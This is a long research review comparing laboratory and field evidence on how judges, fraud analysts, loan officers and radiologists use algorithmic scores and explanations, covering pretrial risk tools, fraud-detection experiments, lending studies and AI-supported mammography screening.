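On these raw counts, the PSA reduced the two kinds of error by about 1.7 percentage points in total, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues' fuller analysis also found no significant improvement. The trial provides no evidence that the PSA helped, but it is too small to rule out a benefit or harm of a few percentage points. Both teams used interim data. Ben-Michael and colleagues' results are based on about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present them as an illustration of the method.

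In a more ambitious analysis, Imai and colleagues had estimated how many people would offend whatever the judge decided, how many would offend only if released on easier terms, and how many would not offend at all. This method requires data on everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's behaviour, but the researchers had no record of what the lawyers said about jobs and families. They therefore repeated the analysis assuming that such unrecorded facts created a weak or moderate link between the decision and the behaviour, and the results stayed largely the same.

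Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would happen if the court followed the PSA alone. Because no group in the trial did this, they could only calculate a range of possible results. Even so, following the PSA would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. They prefer the judge's decisions if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better.

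Two differences may explain why this looks like the reverse of the laboratory result, in which algorithms matched or beat people. First, the Dane County judge had information that the PSA lacked, whereas crowdworkers usually had the same facts as the algorithm or only a few more. Second, the PSA's recommendation reflects a policy about how much risk to accept as well as a prediction. If most people would commit no crime on a signature bond, a policy that imposes more cash bail will tend to make more errors when both kinds of error count equally.

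Other algorithms may do better than the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and estimated that following it could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. To handle the missing outcomes, they relied on the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. Their figures come from simulating a court that follows the model, which real judges do not reliably do.

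### A second trial, without hearings

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, which was larger than the Dane County trial. Judges released 23.6% of people without cash bail when they had the PSA and 18.3% when they did not. With so many cases, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This gives a different impression from the Dane County result, which might suggest that judges take little notice of scores.

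The Utah judges were much harsher than the Dane County judge. The PSA recommended release without bail in about two-thirds of cases, but the judges rejected most of those recommendations even when they saw them. They imposed cash bail against its recommendation in 46.1% of all cases where they saw the PSA, compared with 52.7% of all cases where they did not.

Whether the extra releases were an improvement depends on how bad one considers cash bail compared with a new crime. The more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed cash bail to be, the stronger the evidence for decisions made with the PSA.

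Utah judges made these decisions from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal record they looked up. What a crowdworker sees is closer to this than to the Dane County hearing. A score may matter more when judges have little other information, but the trials cannot confirm this, because the judges, local rules and starting rates of release also differed.

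The paper files also gave the researchers nearly everything the judges had seen, including the officers' statements, so they had better grounds than in Dane County for assuming that no hidden information had influenced the decisions.

### Judges who override scores

Observational studies also find that judges often depart from scores. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score in every pretrial release decision. The scores recommended immediate release without bail for 90% of defendants. According to Green and Chen, the share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its earlier level. Their 2021 paper cites similar findings from elsewhere in the country, where judges overrode recommendations to release more often than recommendations to detain.

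Green and Chen cite ethnographic research in which judges avoided using risk scores because they disliked the idea of a tool that might replace them or monitor their work. A crowdworker doing a one-off task has no such worry, which may be one reason laboratory studies would overestimate how much attention professionals pay to a score.

An override can also be the right decision, since a judge may know something that the score leaves out. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. These judges seemed to make good use of extra information, such as violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will break the terms of release.

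In Virginia, where judges receive a risk score for some sentencing decisions, Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race all predicted whether judges departed from it. Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the score implied. The score's influence also declined over time, whereas it would be expected to grow if judges were gradually handing their decisions over to it.

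Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. They cite an earlier analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. The Utah results appeared three months after the review and broadly fit its conclusion. Releases rose by about five percentage points, which is noticeable but leaves most decisions unchanged.

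Risk scores could have modest effects even if judges use them well, because the tools are not very accurate. When one person reoffends or misses court and another does not, the pretrial scores that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cover are higher for the first person between 64% and 73% of the time. A judge who already knows a defendant's age and criminal record may also learn little from a score based on the same facts.

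### How the laboratory differs from the court

The online experiments and the Dane County trial differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Online experiments | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Person deciding | Crowdworker | Judge |
| Question | How likely is this person to be rearrested? | Signature bond or cash bail, how much, and with what conditions? |
| Information | A short profile | Criminal record, police statement and a hearing |
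| Correct answer | Known for every case | Unknown after cash bail |
| Consequence of a mistake | A smaller bonus | Needless time in jail, or a new crime |
| Accountability | None | A public decision by a named official |

The last three rows are connected. An accuracy bonus penalises overestimates and underestimates of risk in the same way. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime can expect criticism, but nobody can prove that a particular person in jail would have behaved well outside. Judges therefore have a reason for caution that crowdworkers do not, which might explain why many judges override recommendations to release. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Dane County judge was more lenient than the PSA.

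The laboratory finding best supported by evidence from judges is that people follow a risk score only partly. Crowdworkers in Green and Chen's 2019 experiment did worse than the score they were shown because they departed from it, and judges in Dane County, Utah, Kentucky and Virginia also departed from theirs. As in the laboratory, scores still moved decisions toward their recommendations, since agreement with the PSA rose in both trials.

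The evidence is more mixed on whether people know when to depart from a score. Crowdworkers were bad at it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no clear sign that having the PSA improved the Dane County judge's overrides, but Angelova and colleagues found that some judges can beat an algorithm. An experiment on crowdworkers could easily miss this ability, because a short profile gives participants no extra information to use.

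Racial disparity is harder to compare. Imai and colleagues found no significant effect of the PSA on racial differences in the Dane County judge's treatment of men. The Kentucky study also found no effect on racial disparities, though Green and Chen cite several other studies in which scores made them worse. Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. The 2019 experiment measured changes in estimated risk, and a small shift in a judge's estimate may not change the decision. The laboratory result is therefore a reason to check for such effects in each court, but it does not show that they will occur there.

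Neither trial produced a result comparable to the near-tie between crowdworkers and COMPAS, because the judges never had to state a probability. A decision to impose cash bail does not reveal whether the judge thought the risk was 30% or 70%. For the same reason, the trials could not test the finding that scores make people's predictions more accurate. Scores may well improve judges' predictions, and the Dane County trial could still have found no better decisions. Green and Chen's 2021 experiment had already shown that crowdworkers' predictions can improve without their decisions improving.

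None of these studies gave judges and crowdworkers the same cases with the same score, so none can separate the effect of legal experience from that of the courtroom setting. The closest is a vignette study by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, in which 340 judges sentenced a hypothetical defendant. According to Green and Chen, a risk score made the judges more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. Judges, like crowdworkers, may therefore respond to a score differently depending on the defendant, at least in hypothetical cases.

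## Fraud detection: the same analysts in two experiments

The criminal justice studies compared people with different expertise, but almost everything about their tasks differed too. In fraud detection, two experiments used the same people and changed the task. Jesus, Bento and colleagues tested an AI with three professional fraud analysts in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Amarasinghe and colleagues recruited the same three analysts for their 2022 experiment and made the conditions more like the analysts' job. When the analysts saw the AI's score, their accuracy fell in the 2021 experiment and rose in the 2022 one.

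An AI scores every order at a large online shop for its risk of fraud, from 0 to 1,000. The shop automatically approves orders that score below 500, about 82% of the total, and rejects those above 617, about 3%. The analysts review the orders in between, using details such as the items, the addresses, the customer's device and the history of the card. They mostly see the cases in which the AI is least certain, so its score is less informative for them than it is across all orders.

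### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues gave the analysts 1,300 past orders, half of them fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 orders from the details alone, then 200 with the AI's score as well, then 900 with the score and an explanation of it. Each explanation listed the six facts that had affected the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. Three widely used methods (LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter) each generated the explanations for 300 orders.

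The analysts were most accurate without the AI. They were right about 62.0% of orders from the details alone and 51.0% with the score, about the same as guessing. With explanations, they were right between 56.5% and 59.7% of the time. The score did make them faster, reducing the average time per order from 59.5 to 44.6 seconds.

The 2021 paper by Jesus and colleagues concluded that explanations recovered some of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues later described this gain as statistically significant, but the 2021 paper reports that it was not. A shop manager reading the 2021 results could reasonably have hidden the score from analysts unless speed mattered more than accuracy, and added explanations if the score had to stay.

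### Measuring mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the actual fraud rate of 15% and the option to escalate an order to a senior colleague. They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with percent dollar regret, the revenue that the shop loses through wrong decisions as a share of what it could have earned with perfect ones:

regret = [(β + δλ) × value of honest orders blocked + α × value of frauds approved] / [(1 + λ) × value of all honest orders]

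The researchers set the weights using the shop's records and the analysts' advice:

- λ = 3 is the value of a customer's future purchases, as a multiple of the current order. An honest sale is therefore worth 4 times its price.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that the shop loses the sale when it blocks an honest order. The customer might instead pay with another card. The records did not show how often this happens, so the researchers treated both outcomes as equally likely.
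- δ = 0.1 is the chance that the shop also loses the customer's future purchases. Blocking an honest order therefore costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its price.
- α = 3 is the cost of approving a fraudulent order, as a multiple of its price. The shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge to the card company and may attract more fraud.

Suppose two analysts each review 100 orders worth $100, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth 85 × $400 = $34,000 to the shop.

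| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest orders blocked | 10 | 2 |
| Cost at $80 each | $800 | $160 |
| Frauds approved | 5 | 10 |
| Cost at $300 each | $1,500 | $3,000 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 88% |
| Regret | $2,300 / $34,000 = 6.8% | $3,160 / $34,000 = 9.3% |

Analyst B makes fewer mistakes but loses the shop more money, because approving one fraud costs as much as blocking almost four honest orders. Someone who approved all 100 orders without looking at them would have the same accuracy as Analyst A and a regret of 13.2%.

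### The 2022 results

The analysts reviewed 500 orders in each of seven conditions. The experiment repeated the conditions from 2021 and added two kinds of deliberately useless explanation. One kind listed facts picked at random from those available to the AI, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If the content of the real explanations helped, the analysts should have done better with them than with the useless ones.

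| What the analysts saw | Accuracy in 2021 | Accuracy in 2022 | Seconds per order in 2022 | Regret in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME explanation | 58.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
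| With random explanation | Not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant explanation | Not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points with the score, but regret fell by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The analysts blocked 12.0% of honest orders instead of 18.7%, but they caught about half of the frauds either way, so they improved only at avoiding the less costly mistake. The researchers repeated the analysis with other plausible weights and never found a significant difference in regret between conditions.

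The analysts worked faster with the score, though much of the saving depends on an assumption about escalations. The researchers assumed that the senior colleague took ten minutes to resolve each escalated order and was always right, and they included that time in the average. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of orders, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order, and only about six seconds came from the analysts' own work.

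Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or regret compared with the score alone, and they slowed the analysts down. The analysts did about as well with useless explanations as with real ones. LIME had the highest accuracy and the highest regret of the seven conditions, much like Analyst B. However, its regret was not significantly higher than with the score alone.

The analysts nevertheless felt surer with real explanations. They gave the highest confidence rating to 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and to between 27% and 36% with real explanations. They rated the information on the screen much lower when it included the useless explanations, but this did not lead them to escalate more orders. A study based only on these analysts' opinions would have found, wrongly, that real explanations helped.

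Explanations may have made the analysts worse at catching fraud. They caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with real explanations. These differences were not statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, too few to rule out a real decline.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Much of the difference in accuracy arose because the 2022 experiment had a larger share of honest orders, which the analysts usually approved. When they had only the order details in 2021, they blocked 36% of frauds and 16% of honest orders. At those rates, with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77%, almost exactly what it was in 2022, so they were no better at the task in the later experiment.

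The same calculation does not explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other. With the score, the 2021 analysts' accuracy would have been about 72% at the lower fraud rate, still well below the 82% of 2022. Either the analysts used the score differently in the two experiments, or the difference was partly due to chance. The 2021 comparison had only 200 orders in each condition, and its result was significant only by a lenient standard (p = 0.08).

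Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the unrealistic fraud rate may have misled the analysts, who were used to seeing much less fraud. In 2021 the analysts approved roughly three-quarters of the orders even though half were fraudulent, so at least a quarter of their decisions were wrong. Expecting most orders to be legitimate helps at work, but it lowered their accuracy in the experiment. A crowdworker without that expectation might have been less affected by the artificial fraud rate.

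The shop therefore could not learn from the 2021 experiment whether to show its analysts the score, even though they were professionals. Recruiting experts is not enough if they review the wrong cases or are rewarded for the wrong decisions.

The 2022 experiment was closer to the job but still differed from it. One analyst found it less stressful than real work because there were fewer orders to review in the time available. At work, analysts also get feedback on their mistakes, and their managers' priorities change with the season. At least some analysts seem to have checked the explanations more carefully than they would have on the job, which may have exaggerated the delay.

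Both experiments used the same three analysts, the only ones available for this work at the organisation. The results therefore describe its team well, but another team might react differently. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with the score always appearing after the stage without it, so practice could explain part of the improvement in 2022. SHAP was the first explanation that analysts saw that year and the slowest to use, perhaps because they later learned to ignore explanations. The researchers also cannot separate the effect of the new design from that of the analysts' experience in the 2021 experiment.

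### Laypeople as lenders and investors

Experiments on lending often simplify the task much further. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants saw eleven facts about each applicant from a public dataset and judged whether they were creditworthy, before and after seeing the AI's advice. The researchers chose this task partly because the decision depended entirely on those eleven facts, which made it easier to study how participants reached it. But a loan officer can ask for more information, so the task leaves out one of the main things an officer might contribute.

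*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) compared decisions made with one of four kinds of explanation, with AI advice alone, or with no AI. Each participant practised on eight loan requests and then decided on eight more. Such an experiment can show how people react to an unfamiliar system, but eight decisions give them little chance to learn when the system is wrong.

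The way researchers pay participants can also change the result. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions of default to decide on real $10,000 loans. If an explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. An experiment without such bonuses could overestimate how much attention a lender's staff would give to evidence of discrimination.

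Laypeople are suitable participants in studies of decisions they make in their own lives. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. Each participant then received either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could revise the allocation. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios, and adding a short rationale had no detectable effect. Because the participants were real pension savers, the main doubt is whether they would have moved their own money as readily.

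Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) also studied personal finance in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, with 455 participants from Prolific. They classed the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills most highly as "experts" and the rest as "non-experts". For roughly half of the participants, the AI withheld its advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation on two further decisions.

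| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| High self-rated skill | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Low self-rated skill | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Participants who rated themselves as skilled took more advice from an AI that did not always offer it, while the others took slightly less. This pattern disappeared when Wolczynski and colleagues measured skill by participants' accuracy before advice instead of by their self-ratings.

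Wolczynski and colleagues say clearly that their "experts" need not have any professional expertise, but they suggest that the finding could help with professionals who ignore good advice, since professionals tend to consider themselves experts. This is a reasonable hypothesis to test on financial advisers, but the experiment cannot support it, because a professional's confidence comes with training and experience that these participants may not have had. The AI also gave only sound advice, so the experiment could not show whether confident participants were better at rejecting bad advice.

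### Loan officers and real loans

Some recent studies do involve people who work in lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) recruited 149 American loan officers, underwriters and processors, with an average of 12 years' experience, for *Calibrated Coarsening*. Each decided on 50 shortened versions of real applications, and the researchers knew whether the borrowers had repaid on time. They were right about 68% of the time alone and 70% when they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. When the AI told them only whether that chance was above or below 50%, they were right 74% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, and approving every application would have been right 66% of the time.

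The specialists' poor results do not show that experience in lending is worth little. The AI had all the information they had, so they had no useful information to add. They also earned the same 10 cents for approving a good loan as for denying a bad one. When they could choose their own cut-off for the AI's message, many chose one above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders often train their staff to pick out clearly good applicants. As in the 2021 fraud experiment, the scoring may have penalised professionals for habits that make sense at work.

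Officers at a working lender can find out information that the AI does not have. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. An officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. But the officers reduced profit on about 43% of loans. Officers added more value when their notes recorded information such as a family's willingness to help with repayments, and less when the officer and the borrower came from the same place.

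The estimate for the AI is uncertain because nobody observed what would have happened if the company had followed the AI. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have defaulted just as often under the AI's terms. This assumption favours the officers if the AI would have prevented some defaults by lending less or rejecting applications.

Human judgment did less well in a randomised experiment in car lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that profits were 10.2% higher and default rates 6.8% lower when an algorithm assessed the loans than when human underwriters did. The experiment did not test underwriters using the algorithm. Chen and colleagues attribute the underwriters' weaker results partly to their incentive to offer cheap loans to win business, which participants in a typical laboratory task don't have.

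Field experiments have also found benefits from explanations, unlike the 2022 fraud study. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that seeing the reasons had not made evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but had helped them choose the right cases to disagree on. They noticed when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed to contradict one another.

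The benefit of explanations seems to depend on what else the evaluators know. *1 + 1 > 2?* describes a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators given only explanations, or only a large amount of information, did not improve on the algorithm's decisions. Evaluators given both significantly reduced the default rate. The explanations led them to connect facts they had overlooked and to correct some of the algorithm's mistakes. The fraud analysts also had plenty of information about each order, so a lack of information cannot explain why explanations did not help them. But they had less than a minute or so for each order, and the explanations mostly gave them more to read.

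## Mammography: the same radiologists in the laboratory and the clinic

Both fraud experiments took place outside the analysts' ordinary work. In breast screening, researchers have compared how radiologists read the same mammograms (X-rays of the breast) during a normal working day and in a laboratory. A laboratory can reproduce most of the screening task, because the radiologist usually works from the images without meeting the woman, and either clears her or recalls her for further tests. But it cannot easily reproduce how rare cancer is, since only about 3 in 1,000 women who attend screening have it.

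### One hundred test cases in two settings

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) assembled 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Radiologists had caught some of the cancers at screening. They had passed the other mammograms with cancer as normal, but a screening a year or two later revealed the cancer, which was visible in hindsight on the earlier image. The women in the normal cases had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

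The researchers gave the images fictitious names and added them to the screening queue of a large academic hospital over nine months. Spreading them out this way raised the prevalence of cancer in the queue only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and each case went to one of them. None reported noticing that a case was not a real patient. They learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

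Nine months after that phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Clinic | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of cancer | About 1% | 50% |
| Radiologists | 14, with one reading each case | 6, each reading every case |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal cases | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was significant (p < 0.005), but the difference in false alarms was not. The radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were possible to see.

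The set deliberately included cancers that earlier readers had overlooked, so the 30% is not an estimate of the share of cancers radiologists miss in ordinary screening. Comparing the two columns is more informative than looking at either one alone.

### Why rarity changes the decision

Many mammograms are ambiguous, so radiologists need a threshold of suspicion for recalling a woman. Evans and colleagues think the threshold was higher in the clinic because cancer was rarer there. Earlier experiments with non-experts on other visual searches had found that when targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and are less willing to call something doubtful a target.

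A higher threshold can be sensible. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in breasts with cancer as in healthy ones. In a set where half of the cases are cancers, a woman with this shadow has a 91% chance of having cancer. In a screening clinic where 0.3% of women have cancer, her chance is about 3%. A radiologist who treated the two women identically would be ignoring useful information. Evans and colleagues accept that caution about rare events is usually wise, but they doubt that it suits screening, since a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary recall. Their results cannot show where the threshold should be, because that depends on how much worse a missed cancer is.

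Earlier laboratory work supports part of this account. According to Evans and colleagues, Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence and found no change in how well readers separated cancers from normal cases. A reanalysis found that the readers' confidence ratings did change, as expected if their threshold had shifted.

However, a shift in threshold does not fully explain the 2013 figures. The standard model of such decisions assumes that levels of suspicion follow two bell curves of equal width, one for cancers and one for normal cases. Under that model, if the radiologists had only lowered their threshold from its level in the clinic until they missed 12% of cancers, they would have raised false alarms on about 42% of normal cases. In the laboratory, they raised them on 27%. This suggests that they were also better at telling cancers from normal cases in the laboratory, but the clinic results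 come from only 100 readings, so this part of the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What else differed

Ideally, Evans and colleagues would have changed only the prevalence, but they explain that radiologists would notice at once if a screening queue filled up with cancers, and that a laboratory session at a prevalence near 1% would need thousands of normal mammograms. At the pace of the laboratory session, reading 5,000 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, would take each radiologist 150 hours.

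The setting therefore changed along with the prevalence, and the radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should have made them less careful, so it cannot explain why they missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. That is plausible but not certain, because people may concentrate harder for three hours when they know a researcher is scoring them than they do in the middle of a working week.

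Two other explanations look weaker. The same pattern appeared when the researchers counted only the clinic cases that the six laboratory readers had read, so it doesn't seem to arise because those six were better than the other eight. Removing every case that a radiologist had already seen made little difference, so memory of the cases doesn't seem to explain the pattern either.

If prevalence was the main cause, the radiologists adjusted to an artificial base rate within a single session, whereas the fraud analysts seem to have kept the expectations they had formed on the job. An experimenter who changes the base rate therefore cannot reliably predict how professionals will react.

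### The laboratory effect

In a study with a similar aim, *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008), nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms that they had personally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had read there. Both sets contained an unusually high share of cancers. The researchers compared each laboratory recommendation with the original one from the clinic. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035), and they also differed less from one another there (p < 0.01).

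This does not directly contradict the finding that radiologists missed fewer cancers in the laboratory. Gur and colleagues looked at both sensitivity, the share of cancers a radiologist catches, and specificity, the share of healthy women the radiologist correctly clears. A reader who recalls many more women can catch more cancers and still do worse overall. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms through training* (Trieu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that test sets with many cancers tend to make readers recall more women, an effect known as context bias.

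Context bias is probably not the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the 2013 experiment did not do worse overall in the laboratory. The choice of cases may also matter. Doctors often discover a cancer because a radiologist recalled the woman, so a collection of known cancers can favor the clinic reading by including many that it caught. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their cases before the clinic readings.

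A laboratory score might still be useful if it identified the better radiologists. Miglioretti and colleagues describe a study by Rutter and Taplin in which 27 American radiologists read a test set of 113 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Radiologists with high specificity on the test tended to have high specificity in practice too (correlation 0.41), but the study found no evidence of a similar link for sensitivity. Soh and colleagues found moderate correlations, between 0.30 and 0.57, for several measures. The correlations may be weak partly because the clinic figures are imprecise. A radiologist who reads 2,000 screening mammograms a year will see roughly six to ten cancers, too few for a reliable estimate of sensitivity.

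### Computer-aided detection

The gap between laboratory and clinic had expensive consequences when radiologists first began using software in mammography. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on the image for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, when most of the evidence came from selected sets of images.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* (2003) shows CAD's early promise. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms that earlier readers had passed as normal, 31 of them from women who later turned out to have cancer. With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2% without it. But they also recalled more of the healthy cases, 23.9% compared with 16.9%, and this rate rose for all 19 radiologists.

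The software may have done little more than lower the radiologists' threshold for recall. Under the same bell-curve model, if radiologists without CAD had recalled 23.9% of healthy cases, they would have found about 41% of the cancers, almost exactly what they found with it. CAD marked nearly three places per case on average and put at least one mark on 82% of the healthy cases, so it gave radiologists many reasons for suspicion but little help in deciding which suspicions were right.

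Hospitals adopted CAD quickly after Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the programme.

The best evidence on its effect in practice came later, from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of American mammography registries. Its researchers compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it. The 271 radiologists in the study had read images from 323,973 women, taken between 2003 and 2009. Linked cancer registries showed which women received a diagnosis within a year.

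| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was significant. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the result, so inexperience with the software is an unlikely explanation. Among the 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it.

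That last figure needs caution because nobody assigned mammograms to CAD at random. If clinics used CAD more often for difficult cases, it would look worse than it was. Still, CAD could plausibly do harm. Taplin and colleagues had found in a reader study that radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible abnormalities suspicious when CAD had not marked them.

The consortium's researchers also pointed out that the software's marks are rarely right when cancer is as rare as it is in practice. Even on an optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. Radiologists who learn that almost every mark is false have good reason to pay little attention to them.

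By then, CAD was costing over $400 million a year in the United States. In a commentary on the results that MDedge summarised, the physician Joshua Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare's coverage of CAD. He argued that society should not invest widely in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice.

### Current AI in reader studies

Today's systems learn from large collections of mammograms instead of searching for features that programmers specified, and their results in reader studies are better than CAD's. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one study in which AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%. Because both rose, a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. Reading time hardly changed.

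The same recommendations summarise comparisons of radiologists with AI working alone. The comparisons use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. In reader studies of standard mammograms, the AUC was 0.87 for AI and 0.81 for radiologists. But when researchers compared AI with radiologists' original decisions in real screening programmes, the two performed about equally well.

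The laboratory effect would produce this pattern. If radiologists do worse in the laboratory than at work, a reader study makes any competing AI look better than it should, because the setting lowers the radiologists' performance but not the AI's. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) examined 14 studies of AI working alone and found no sign that results depended on whether researchers had added extra cancers to the sample.

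An AI's threshold can still fail to carry over for other reasons. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The system caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers also ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and had to set a new threshold because its scores had shifted.

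### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared double reading with AI-supported reading in the Swedish national programme, randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI-supported screening worked. The AI gave each mammogram in its group a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before switching on the marks. They were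 also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Sixteen radiologists read the mammograms as part of their normal work. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's to read. The same people therefore worked in both groups, so the AI group did not simply have better radiologists.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after at least two years of follow-up. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

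| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 338 / 420 = 80.5% | 262 / 355 = 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists supported by AI found 29% more cancers at screening, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. These are large effects, and the additional cancers are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

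The result for interval cancers is less clear. The trial tested whether AI-supported reading increased them by no more than 20%. The data met that criterion, as they are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", but the fall from 93 to 82 could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) also describes the fall as non-significant.

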